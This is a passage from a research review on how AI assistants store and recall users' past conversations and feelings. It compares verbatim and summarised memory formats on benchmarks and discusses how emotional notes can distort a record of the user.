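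Levine's Perot study found no general tendency to overestimate past feelings, and after the 2016 election people overestimated their anger but underestimated their happiness and fear. *Forgetting Feelings* suggests that the error depends on the kind of feeling. A month after the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections, people underestimated how strongly they had felt about the result but overestimated the intensity of their general mood, and they remembered their mood less accurately. Maya may therefore remember her annoyance about the birthday more accurately than her general mood in March.

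How someone feels in the evening can affect how they remember the day's emotions. In *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, Mill, Realo and Allik (2016) prompted 110 Estonians seven times a day for two weeks to record their feelings. When people were tired, they remembered the day as having had more negative emotion and less happiness than they had reported at the time.

These studies gave people a list of emotions to rate, which makes remembering easier. When people had to name the emotion themselves, they did much worse. In a survey about September 11 that Castillo and colleagues describe, people used a similar word for their original feelings only about 40% of the time after a year. *Long-term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (Hirst, 2009) reports that people remembered their emotional reactions less well than where they were or who told them the news. A one-word label is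 therefore the part of the experience that people are least likely to repeat, so if Maya later disagrees with her profile, that is only weak evidence that either is wrong.

### Changing someone's mind about a parent

If current opinions shape remembered feelings, changing the opinion should change the memory, and exam results offer a natural way to test this. *Predicted and remembered emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2020) describes students who rated their anxiety just before an exam and recalled it a week later. Compared with students who hadn't yet received their grades, those who had done well underestimated their anxiety and those who had done badly overestimated it. In another experiment, however, students who had done well overestimated how nervous they had been. Perhaps a good result can make the worry seem silly or the achievement seem bigger.

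In *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions*, Patihis and Herrera (2024) changed people's opinions directly. They randomly assigned 301 American adults to four groups. One group wrote about recent occasions when their mother had shown qualities such as warmth, generosity and competence. A second wrote about occasions when she had lacked these qualities, a third criticised a teacher in the same way, and a fourth wrote nothing. Everyone then rated their mother as she was now and recalled how happy they had felt towards her at about ages 6, 11 and 14.

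On a five-point scale, people who had written criticism rated their mothers 2.87 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who had written praise and 3.67 for those who had written nothing. The praise group also remembered more childhood happiness than the criticism group, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The writing affected current feelings more than remembered ones. A second experiment with 202 people found similar but weaker patterns.

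A questionnaire of about 19 minutes was enough to change people's memories of a period of years. The prompts didn't suggest any particular event, although asking for examples of coldness presupposes that there were some. Nobody had asked the participants about their mothers when the participants were six, so the experiment can't show which group remembered more accurately. Maya could likewise come to remember earlier birthdays differently after an evening spent listing her sister's faults, with or without a chatbot that encourages her.

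### What an emotion word does to memory

Labelling a feeling might affect how a person remembers it, even if nobody argues for the label. In *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026) propose the constructionist model of emotional memory. It starts from the theory that the body supplies only a rough feeling, pleasant or unpleasant and calm or aroused, and that the person turns this into anger or fear by interpreting it with concepts she has learned. The model predicts that the concept she uses then biases her memory towards features that fit it.

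West and colleagues imagine two people who have similar injuries stitched in hospital, though nobody has run this as an experiment. One finds it frightening and may later remember a bigger needle, while the other finds it disgusting and may remember a dirtier room.

Researchers showed people faces with ambiguous expressions and asked them to explain why the person was, say, angry. People later remembered the face as angrier than it had been. The effect also appeared with invented emotions, called "blurp" and "gep", on the faces of computer-generated aliens.

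| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An emotion word biases memory towards features that fit it | Supported for faces, with words that experimenters supplied |
| The same happens with events, and with emotion concepts people apply by themselves | Untested |
| Emotion affects memory less in people who know less about emotion concepts | Some support, from people who struggle to identify their feelings and patients with a dementia that destroys conceptual knowledge |
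| The context people are given for something neutral changes how well they remember it | Supported: people remembered things better after learning that contaminated hands had touched them |
| A person's own emotional ratings predict her memory better than average ratings do | Preliminary, unpublished |
| The same emotion affects memory differently across situations and cultures | Untested |

Whether an assistant's notes could distort a memory depends largely on when a word has its effect, which is unknown. In the face experiments, people had the word while they were looking at the face, so it may have changed what they took in. If so, a note that Maya first reads in June comes too late to have that effect. But if the word changes how people reconstruct the memory later, reading "deep resentment" could make the birthday seem more bitter. West and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and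 the broken-glass experiment makes the second at least plausible.

Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, stress that the gist people store can include a label they applied as the event happened, such as "hostile" or "embarrassed". So Maya may have had the word "annoyed" in her memory since March, even without a note.

### Does emotion make false memories more likely?

The evidence is mixed on whether people remember upsetting events especially well or especially badly. Yin, Zhou and Li (2024), in *Contradictory findings in the study of emotional false memory*, reviewed experiments on false memories that arise without anyone suggesting them, and found support for both.

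Many of the experiments used DRM lists, which contain related words but leave out the word that connects them. One negative list includes "risk", "harm" and "threat" but not "danger". In one experiment, people falsely recalled the missing word more often for neutral lists than for negative ones, but falsely recognised it more often for negative lists. A replication attempt found the difference in recognition but not in recall. Negative photographs often produced fewer errors than neutral ones, but one team found that they produced more errors when it made the test pictures by flipping and recolouring three originals, so that they all looked alike.

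Experiments that put people in a mood before they studied neutral words are no more consistent. Some found that a negative mood reduced false memories. In others, only arousal seemed to matter, but the results conflicted on whether high or low arousal caused more errors.

Yin and colleagues trace the conflict mainly to differences in method. Pictures are easier to remember than words, and tests of recall and recognition measure different things. Researchers also differ in whether they hold arousal constant when they compare pleasant and unpleasant material. A photograph of a warship is more unpleasant and more arousing than one of a bookshelf, so an experiment that compares them can't show which property affected memory. The word lists also vary in how concrete the words are and how strongly they bring the missing word to mind.

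None of this is about people's memory of their own feelings. It gives an assistant no reason to trust Maya's account more or less because she was upset.

### When Maya and the record disagree

Suppose that in June Maya tells the assistant, "I wasn't angry with my sister that night. I was worried about Mum." The transcript still has her dated "so done" message. That message would disprove a claim that she had never complained about her sister, but it can't disprove that she was worried. She was asking for help with a text, and people don't type everything they feel into such a request.

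An emotional summary written in March, such as "was annoyed with her sister", can't have been influenced by anything Maya learned later. But it records one interpretation of one message, and that interpretation could have been wrong even at the time.

Maya's new account could be a distortion. If she and her sister have since made up, Levine's results suggest she will tend to remember being less angry than she was. It could also be a legitimate reappraisal. Perhaps she learned in April that her mother had been ill that week, and now understands why the forgotten birthday bothered her so much. People sometimes recognise only later that they were frightened or hurt. Either change would count as an error under Levine's method, which uses the first rating as the truth. That is a sensible way to measure change across hundreds of people, but it can't establish what Maya felt that evening.

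Her sentence may also combine a claim about how she felt in March with a judgement she has made since. An assistant would present her June view as a record of March if it replaced "annoyed" with "worried" and kept the old date, but if it insisted on "annoyed", it would treat a model's guess as better evidence than her own account. If Maya wants to know what she felt in March, the assistant can quote her message and acknowledge that the message doesn't settle the question.

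## Which format preserves what the user said?

An assistant can quote a user's old message only if the message is still stored and the search finds it. Researchers have measured how often memory systems keep and find what users said, mostly by comparing verbatim records with extracted facts or session summaries. Few have tested emotional summaries, so the evidence covers facts such as birthdays much better than feelings such as resentment.

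### How researchers test recall

In a typical test, a system stores a long series of dated conversations and then answers questions about them. A second model compares each answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong.

Most studies use two collections of conversations and questions, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which Tao An (2026) describes in *Fidelity Before Structure*. LoCoMo has ten long conversations, each between two speakers, and 1,986 questions. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others depend on dates or on facts from several places. Another 446 ask about things that never came up, and the correct response is to decline to answer. Many studies drop these, which leaves 1,540 questions. LongMemEval's usual version has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. It also tests whether a system's answers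 reflect changes in facts about the user. In both collections, models generated the conversations, and people checked them and wrote the questions.

*A-MBER* (2026), which introduces a test of emotional memory, notes that neither collection checks whether a model can use past conversations to interpret how a user feels now. Some designers keep feelings out of the notes. For example, the prompt for combining notes in *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) allows only facts and forbids emotional adjectives and claims about personality.

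### Three stored formats and three kinds of search

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (March 2026), Yuan, Su and Yao tested three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. They used GPT-5-mini and LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions. One store held raw chunks of three turns each, another held extracted facts, and the third held a one-paragraph summary of each session. The summary prompt asked for emotional states along with events, plans and preferences, so some summaries may have included emotional content, but Yuan, Su and Yao didn't score that content separately.

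The keyword search looked for stored items that shared words with the question, and the embedding search looked for items with similar meanings. The combined search took the best candidates from both, and another model, GPT-5.2, picked the best five. The answering model always received five items.

| Stored format | Keyword search | Embedding search | Combined search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
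| Raw chunks | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 66.3% |
| Session summaries | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| Average | 57.1% | 73.4% | 77.2% | |

Changing the search method raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 77.2%. The stored format changed it by only 3 to 8 points with the two better search methods, as Yuan and colleagues report, but their range doesn't hold for keyword search, where summaries scored 13 points higher than extracted facts. Raw chunks scored highest with both of the better methods, even though storing them doesn't require a model and they covered less of the conversation. Five chunks span only fifteen turns, while five summaries span five whole sessions.

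Most wrong answers occurred because the five items didn't contain the necessary information. When the model received at least one relevant item, it seldom answered incorrectly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that designers would gain more from better search than from more elaborate notes. However, they count a missing detail as a retrieval failure whether the search missed it or the note never contained it, so we can't tell from their study how much detail the notes had lost.

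### The missing "everywhere"

In An's example of such a loss, a user asks an assistant to "use type hints everywhere", meaning that all the code should label the kinds of data it handles. A summary turns this into "the user prefers type hints", so a rule without exceptions becomes a preference. In a test with invented conversations, systems that relied on summaries exactly reproduced details like this 14% of the time, compared with 91% for systems that retrieved the original wording. Similarly, the session summary of Maya's chat mentions that her sister had forgotten their mother's birthday but leaves out "again".

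An then tested extracted notes against raw chunks, keeping the search, the answering model and the grader the same. Each note was a short entry of a set type, such as a decision, event or relationship, with a brief supporting quotation.

| Questions | Raw chunks | Extracted notes |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, harder types (699) | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| LoCoMo, single facts (841) | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| LongMemEval (500) | 67.4% | 45.4% |

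The raw chunks may have had an advantage because they were longer, but when An let the system retrieve up to 60 notes instead of 15, accuracy on the harder LoCoMo questions rose only to 29.2%. Storing the notes alongside the chunks gave 42.5%, which isn't reliably different from chunks alone. The lower accuracy therefore came from discarding the text, and taking notes did no detectable harm when the text was kept. When An deleted random parts of the chunks, accuracy fell steadily, to 9.0% when only a fifth of the text remained.

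An built CogCanvas, the system that produced the losing notes, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result. A different note format might do better. In one set of invented conversations, every planted fact matched one of the note types. On questions that required combining facts, answers based on the notes passed 81% of the time, compared with about 25% for answers based on the raw chunks. Extraction can work when the designer knows in advance what kind of fact will matter.

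### Choosing what to keep before the question arrives

Nobody knew in advance which details of Maya's chat would matter. In March, the obvious point of the conversation was that she wanted help with a text. In June, she may want to know whether she wrote "again", whether she was joking or what the assistant suggested. The write step has to select details before she asks any of these questions, and *MemFit* (2026) argues that whatever this step discards can't be recovered. With a verbatim record, the system can wait for the question and then select the details that are relevant to it.

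A correct answer requires the store to keep the detail, the search to find it and the model to use it properly. If the chances of these are K, F and U, each counting only the cases where the previous step succeeded, the chance of success is

K × F × U

A complete verbatim record keeps every detail. Notes keep fewer, but a search may find a larger share of them because there is less irrelevant text. As an invented example, suppose that notes keep 70% of the details, the search finds 95% of those, and the model correctly uses 95% of what it receives from either format. The notes then succeed about 63% of the time. A verbatim record succeeds 76% of the time if the search finds 80% of the details, but only 57% of the time if it finds 60%. Which format does better in a study can therefore depend on how good the study's search is.

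Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, separated the loss caused by note-taking from the loss caused by search. They used a third collection, BEAM, which marks the turns that support each answer, and gave the answering model exactly those turns or the notes derived from them, with no search. Four of the six note-taking systems still did much worse than raw text, so their notes had apparently lost information. The other two, including MemoryBank, which stores the original turns as well as summaries, came close to raw text but scored 21 to 22 points lower when they had to search. Raw text lost about as much when the system had to search, so keeping Maya's exact words prevents the loss from note-taking but not the loss from search.

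### A product that stores the original messages

True Memory is a product designed around this argument. *Storage Is Not Memory* (Adler and Zehavi, 2026) describes how it stores messages word for word and does most of its processing when it searches them. The search combines keywords and embeddings, adjusts the ranking, and then has another model reorder the results. True Memory correctly answered 93.0% of the questions in LoCoMo and 87.8% of those in LongMemEval. Mem0, a widely used system that stores extracted facts, scored 61.4% on LoCoMo with the same answering model.

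Adler and Zehavi work for Sauron Labs and were testing their own design. Their grader accepted answers with roughly the right meaning, which they acknowledge raises the scores above those from stricter tests. EverMemOS, which converts conversations into structured notes, scored 94.5% on LoCoMo, so a system doesn't need a purely verbatim store to do well.

The version Adler and Zehavi tested also differs from the product. The product normally filters out messages that seem unimportant or repetitive, but they switched the filter off because the tests give higher scores for remembering everything. The filter treats short replies such as "ok" as noise. If Maya wrote only "ok" about the assistant's draft, the product could lose the only sign that she accepted it.

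Another test used 357 questions that an early version had got wrong. Given the full conversation, the same model answered 92% of them correctly, so most of the errors came from the search missing words that were in the conversation.

### Which questions favour which format?

Several groups repeated the comparison in the second half of 2026, and raw text usually won or tied. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain search of raw text with up to twelve memory systems. The plain search came first in six of seven combinations of test and model, although its lead on LongMemEval was only 0.13 points.

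*When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) compares raw turns with extracted memories in a test whose rules the researchers fixed in advance. When each question came with about 250 tokens of either, raw turns scored half a point lower, well within the five-point margin the researchers had set for calling them no worse. Extracted memories cost 3,061 times as much to write. Each method also correctly answered about 70 questions that the other got wrong, so the two may have different strengths despite their similar average scores.

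Zhou and colleagues broke down their LongMemEval results by question type. For each type, the table shows the best of three raw-text methods and the best of six note-taking systems, with examples of what Maya might ask.

| Type of question | Maya's example | Raw text | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | "Whose birthday did my sister forget?" | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Something the assistant said | "What was in the text you drafted?" | 96.4% | 92.9% |
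| The user's preferences | "Suggest a restaurant I'd like." | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| A fact that has changed | "Where does my sister live now?" | 88.9% | 79.2% |
| Several conversations | "How many birthdays has she forgotten?" | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| Dates and order | "Was that before the family dinner?" | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Something never mentioned | "What did I say about my brother?" | 70.0% | 76.7% |

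Notes won only on questions about things the user had never mentioned. With 30 such questions, the difference is just two answers, but notes also won on this type in BEAM, by 76.2% to 61.2%. An found the same on LoCoMo's trap questions, though both formats did badly. The model correctly refused to answer 15.0% of the time with extracted notes and 6.5% with raw chunks. An's explanation is that a search of raw text nearly always turns up something related, which the model then treats as an answer, whereas a sparse store often returns nothing usable. If so, a system can score better on these questions by storing less. In An's LongMemEval test, a system that kept only the last five turns refused correctly 93% of the time because it could answer almost nothing.

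These test results weaken one of the main arguments for verbatim records, that an assistant with Maya's exact words can reject the false claim that she said she hated her sister. The models often accepted a false premise even when they had the original text. An assistant would need to check the wording before answering, and An found no method that increased refusals without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

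Raw text doesn't always score higher on changed facts and dates either. In Bao and colleagues' LongMemEval results, a note-taking system called Memora scored 97.4% on changed facts, compared with 91.0% for raw text, and 89.5% on questions about time, compared with 81.5%. *Memory Tax* (2026) examined questions that were answered correctly using written memories but incorrectly using raw search. In some, the note had replaced a phrase like "last week" with a date, or explicitly stated a preference the user had mentioned only in passing. In others, the system had combined facts from separate conversations or acted on a request to forget something.

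Raw search and memory systems both have more trouble when a change to one fact affects another. If Maya's sister moves abroad, a plan to hold the dinner at her flat no longer works, even if Maya never cancels it. In tests by Bao and colleagues using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raw search scored about 4% on such questions and the best memory system about 9%. The same model scored 82% when it received all the relevant original text, so it could usually work out the consequences once it had the evidence.

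Detailed material is better kept in its original wording. *JustMem* (2026) says compact notes may not preserve details such as the assistant's plans, code and structured answers. The same is true of Maya's drafted text, since a note that the assistant "helped with a message" won't help her find a sentence she liked.

### Richer notes and firmer instructions

Notes vary widely in quality, and a fuller one can easily be better than a bare fact. *Drawing on Memory* (Stern and Nadel, 2026) tested dual-trace encoding, in which a model stores each fact with a short imagined scene. For a user who had raised $200 at a bake sale and run five kilometres in 35 minutes, the scene was a corkboard with a race bib next to a church bulletin. The idea comes from experiments in which people remembered words better after drawing them.

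On 99 LongMemEval questions, the system with scenes scored 73.7% and the one with facts alone scored 53.5%. Scenes raised the score by 40 points on questions about time, 30 on questions that spanned several conversations and 25 on questions about facts that had changed. They made no difference on questions about facts from a single conversation. Each of these types had only 20 questions, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but the overall gain is too large to be chance.

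Stern and Nadel didn't include a version that searched the raw text, so their result shows that a rich note can beat a poor one, but not whether either would beat Maya's actual messages. Some of the benefit may come from dates and circumstances that a transcript would also contain. The corkboard in the scene was invented, and each scene ends with a warning that it isn't evidence. Maya would need the same warning if the assistant stored a scene of her glaring at her phone in the kitchen.

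How a system presents a note can also matter. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested requests that depended on something the user had established earlier but didn't mention it. Rewriting the retrieved notes as standing instructions and telling the model to apply them anyway raised the number of requirements it met from 10 to 18 out of 19 in one set of tests, and from 8 to 15 out of 19 in the hardest set. With an ordinary summary of the same notes, the model met 8 out of 20 in the first set and 12 out of 18 in the hardest.

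The numbers are small, and all the versions started from model-written notes. But unlike most recall tests, this one requires the assistant to recognise that a memory matters when the user hasn't asked about it. Maya, for example, asks for help with a family dinner without asking what she said about her sister. A standing instruction makes the assistant more likely to make that connection, but it would also make the assistant act on "harbours deep resentment" if the note contained that phrase.

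### What raw text costs

The simplest way to use a verbatim record is to give the model all of it every time, but this uses many tokens and can produce poor answers. In Zhou and colleagues' LongMemEval test, the model used about 95,700 tokens per question and answered only 22.2% of questions correctly. Searching the same text for ten relevant turns took about 1,800 tokens and raised accuracy to 78.0%. The irrelevant material evidently made it harder for the model to use the part that mattered.

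The size of this effect depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly small one, Qwen3-30B. With GPT-5-mini, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that the full transcript was significantly more accurate than Mem0's extracted facts on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. But when Bao and colleagues gave their model 120 search results instead of 15, its score on another memory test fell by 14.6 points.

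Writing notes costs money, but they usually save some each time the assistant reads them. *Beyond the Context Window* estimates that with a history of 100,000 tokens, extracted facts become cheaper than the full transcript after about ten requests. The saving is smaller if the system searches the transcript instead of sending all of it. In one comparison, raw chunks cost 65% more per question than extracted notes but produced more correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was similar, at $12.50 for chunks and $11.90 for notes.

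Writing the notes also takes time. The systems that Zhou and colleagues tested took about 6 minutes to 3.5 hours to process each LongMemEval history. In a test by Bao and colleagues, a single conversation of nearly a million tokens took 20 minutes to index as raw text and almost 27 hours to process with the slowest note-taking system.

An assistant could store less text by keeping only the user's messages verbatim. This was the best raw-text method on average in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison. It would also prevent the assistant from mistaking a line in its own draft for something Maya wrote, but the assistant couldn't later tell her what the draft said.

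Notes were most useful when the answering model was very small or had room for only a few hundred tokens of memory. On LongMemEval, the advantage of notes shrank as Zhou and colleagues moved to larger models in the same family. The main commercial assistants use even larger models, so notes probably have a smaller accuracy advantage there, though they may still save money.

### When the test includes feelings

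Two studies from the second half of 2026 come closer to Maya's case. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system for AI companions that writes session summaries, tags them with emotions and is more likely to keep emotional moments. Its summaries are the closest to affective summaries in any of the comparisons. Most of the researchers had ties to the company that makes the system.

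Across four models, replies based on these notes scored 0.42 points higher for emotional intelligence than replies based on the full transcript, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the notes had no clear advantage over searching the verbatim text. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notes scored 4.26 and retrieved chunks of conversation scored 4.14, a difference too small to show which is better with only 52 test cases. Mem0's extracted facts scored 4.46. The retrieved chunks were clearly better than the notes for following a user's preferences about content, scoring 74% to the notes' 63%. Fang and colleagues didn't test their notes without the emotion tags, so the tags may have contributed nothing.

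With Google's Gemini, the notes reduced accuracy by ten points on questions about whether something was fiction or reality. This matters for jokes because a summary can drop the "lol" from Maya's complaint in the same way it can drop the sign that a statement came from a story.

*MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, which store various mixtures of facts, profiles and other notes, on the emotional histories of invented users. Overall, a model with the full transcript scored 0.68 out of 1, and the best memory system scored 0.42. The memory systems did better on questions about past feelings, scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 compared with 0.58 for the transcript. However, a model with no memory scored 0.54 on those questions, so it could apparently guess many of the answers. The transcript's largest lead was in spotting contradictions between old and new statements,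 where it scored 0.91 and the best memory system scored 0.28. The paper's example is a user with a peanut allergy who says they love peanuts, a contradiction that an assistant can catch without understanding anyone's feelings.

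## Can a model record a user's feelings accurately, and does it help?

The note "was annoyed with her sister" could fit Maya's message well and still be wrong about how she felt that evening. To test such a note, researchers can compare it with how other people read the message or with what the writer says she felt. Using other readers is cheap, and most collections of emotion-labelled text work this way.

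Agreement with other readers shows only that a message makes the same impression on most people. If five strangers and a model all took "so done" for anger when Maya was rolling her eyes, they would agree and all be wrong. A note in her memory profile is a claim about what she felt, so her own report is the better standard. People misremember their feelings, but a report made soon afterwards avoids much of that problem.

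### Comparing labels with the writer's own

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users. The users ticked every emotion they thought their own post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

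In the table, precision is the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader also chose. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. All figures are averages across the 28 categories.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
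| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models beat both groups of people only because they found more of the authors' emotions. Their precision was no better than that of similar readers, and roughly six in ten of their labels were wrong by the author's own account. Precision probably matters more for a memory system, because a note that adds an emotion may lead the assistant to act on something Maya never felt, while a note that omits one leaves it with a little less information about her.

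Labels matched best when authors more or less named the emotion, with words such as "happy" or "thank you", and poorly when the text had few clues. One author ticked love, excitement and optimism for a short, cheerful post introducing a pet dove. Other authors ticked "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

The test was harsh in some ways. Answering "annoyed" counted as a miss if the author had chosen "angry", and many posts were replies from Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see. An assistant can usually see the rest of the conversation.

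Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer texts in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, averaging about 95 words, which a chatbot had compiled from people's answers to its questions. The people then labelled their own feelings and rated how strong they were. Five strangers read each of 500 accounts, then labelled and rated what they thought the person had felt. In the table, higher label scores and lower errors are better.

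| Compared with the writer's own report | Human readers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Positive emotion labels (F1) | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Error in strength of negative feeling | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Error in strength of positive feeling | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Both models were better than the average stranger at naming unpleasant feelings and at judging how strong any feeling was. They were worse at naming pleasant feelings, and often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. This gap may not be large, since it nearly disappears when F1 is pooled over all the accounts instead of averaged account by account. But if a system detects Maya's irritation more reliably than her affection, its record of how she feels about her family would gradually become gloomier than her actual feelings.

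Feelings are harder to infer from spoken messages. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used 273 recorded monologues. Straight after talking, the speakers rated how pleasant their feelings were and how activated they felt, meaning how calm or worked up. Models predicted these ratings from the sound or from a transcript. On a measure of agreement where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement, most models scored about 0.3 for pleasantness and all scored close to 0 for activation. Human observers did about as badly. A model might therefore correctly infer from a voice message that Maya was unhappy with her sister, but not whether she was furious or just tired.

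Agreement on pleasantness reached 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues and was near zero for the least significant. The same language model assigned the significance scores and made the best predictions, so the size of this difference is uncertain. The result is still encouraging for emotional notes, because a designer would mainly want them for personally significant subjects like Maya's family.

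### When a model reads its own interpretation

Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles giving an assistant an emotional summary. They gave each model the original account plus an explanation of how the writer saw the event, including whether it fitted her goals, how much control she had and who was responsible. The explanation came from the writer in one version and from the model in another.

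The writer's explanation helped the models predict how she had rated the event, but made little difference to their emotion labels. The model's own explanation lowered F1 for negative emotions by 0.055 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.103 for GPT-5.2, enough to put GPT-5.2 behind the human readers it had outperformed. It also made both models less accurate about how strong the negative feelings were. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their explanations, and suggest that this may have misled the models.

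The models made these errors even though their input still included the full account. If the same happens with memory, keeping Maya's message next to the note "harbours deep resentment" may not stop the note from distorting how the assistant reads the message. But the experiment used fresh explanations of a single event, and a short note retrieved two months later might have a weaker or stronger effect.

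A system could reduce the damage by marking doubtful notes, but it would need to identify them first. Sun and colleagues tested whether four smaller models could predict which aspects of an event human readers would disagree about, and the models did little better than chance.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined memories that ChatGPT saved from real conversations. The data came from 80 users who had requested it under European privacy law and donated it for research. Their histories contained 2,050 saved memories, and ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a detectable request from the user.

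Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the memories. It classified 52% as containing psychological content, which covers wants, plans and beliefs as well as feelings. Of these, 73% included a desire and 14% an emotion, so about 7% of all the memories, or roughly 150, included an emotion. One recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

GPT-4o also judged how well each memory followed from the user's history.

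| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated 50 memories themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. A typical weak entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Some low ratings were unfair because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have.

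The history that GPT-4o used for these ratings included earlier memories, so one memory could count as support for the next. This probably didn't inflate the ratings much, since the average was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation.

So ChatGPT's older system rarely made things up. These memories predate the June 2026 architecture, so the percentages may not apply to the new system. The percentages also cover every kind of memory, and a system could be much less reliable about feelings such as loneliness than about job interviews and favourite bands.

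A good rating also doesn't show that a note recorded the user's feeling correctly, because GPT-4o compared the notes with the text and had no report from the user. "User is fed up with her sister" would probably count as a paraphrase of Maya's message, whether she was seriously fed up or joking. When people in Li's study ticked "neutral" for an emotional-sounding post they had written, a note could have matched the post but misstated how the writer felt.

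### How a bad evening becomes a trait

Personality psychologists often place passing states and lasting traits at opposite ends of a continuum, with goals and plans in between. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's psychological memories leaned towards the lasting end, with far more desires and intentions than emotions. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of saving details that will stay useful, which is sensible because users don't need an assistant to remember a brief bad mood.

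But the same aim may encourage a model to make a passing feeling sound permanent. If the model thinks Maya's annoyance is worth saving at all, "has a difficult relationship with her sister" is easier to justify than "was annoyed with her sister on the evening of 12 March", because only the first looks useful for future conversations. Dash and colleagues give a real memory that reads like a trait: the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". That could be an accurate account of something the person had said many times or a generalisation from one nervous evening, and the wording would be the same.

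Maya's habits add to the problem because she asks for help when something has gone wrong and is unlikely to report a pleasant lunch with her sister. Even if every note is accurate, the assistant has a biased sample of the relationship.

Some systems then make the sample more biased. ZifaMem, the memory system for AI companions that Fang and colleagues tested, turns a session summary into a long-term memory if its importance score is at least 0.5 or if the session had an emotional peak. Suppose that Maya mentions her sister in ten conversations and has an angry outburst in two of them. Both outbursts are saved as emotional peaks. If two of the other eight conversations pass the importance test, half of the assistant's long-term memories of the sister come from outbursts, compared with a fifth of the conversations.

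Retrieval can tilt the balance further. ZifaMem ranks long-term memories with the formula

0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

where similarity measures how well the memory matches the current request, and strength depends on things like age, frequency of use and recorded emotion. When Maya asks about the family dinner, a pleasant lunch might have a similarity of 0.8 but only 0.3 for strength and importance, which gives it a score of about 0.48. An outburst with a similarity of 0.5 and 0.8 for the other two would score about 0.70. These values are invented, but they show how a strong emotion can outweigh relevance.

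Treating a feeling as one of a series is safer. In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues gave a model different summaries of how a user's emotions had changed during a conversation. The model replied better with a running estimate of the user's mood and its direction than with the latest reading alone (17 wins, 2 losses, 19 undecided). But the running estimate did no better than a simple average of the last three readings (12 wins, 20 losses). The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and the judge's verdict sometimes depended on the order of the replies. Still, a few recent readings seem enough to avoid relying on a single bad moment, and they don't require any judgement about Maya's character.

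### Do other facts about the user change the reading?

Ordinary biographical facts in a memory profile can also affect how a model interprets emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, a separate team at Amazon (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding with and without a user profile. In one question, the model has to choose what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The correct answer is joy, but in the researchers' illustration, a model chose pride when the profile described a privileged user and relief when it described a disadvantaged one.

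The profiles covered the user's demographics, family background, social connections and resources, but contained no notes about feelings. The researchers first removed nine of the 42 questions because the right answer might reasonably depend on who was involved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
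| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Eleven of the 15 models changed significantly, and nearly all of those got worse. GPT-OSS 20B improved, and the change for Qwen3 4B could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop amounts to about four more wrong answers on the 33 remaining questions. Several of the stronger models also did worse for disadvantaged users than for advantaged ones.

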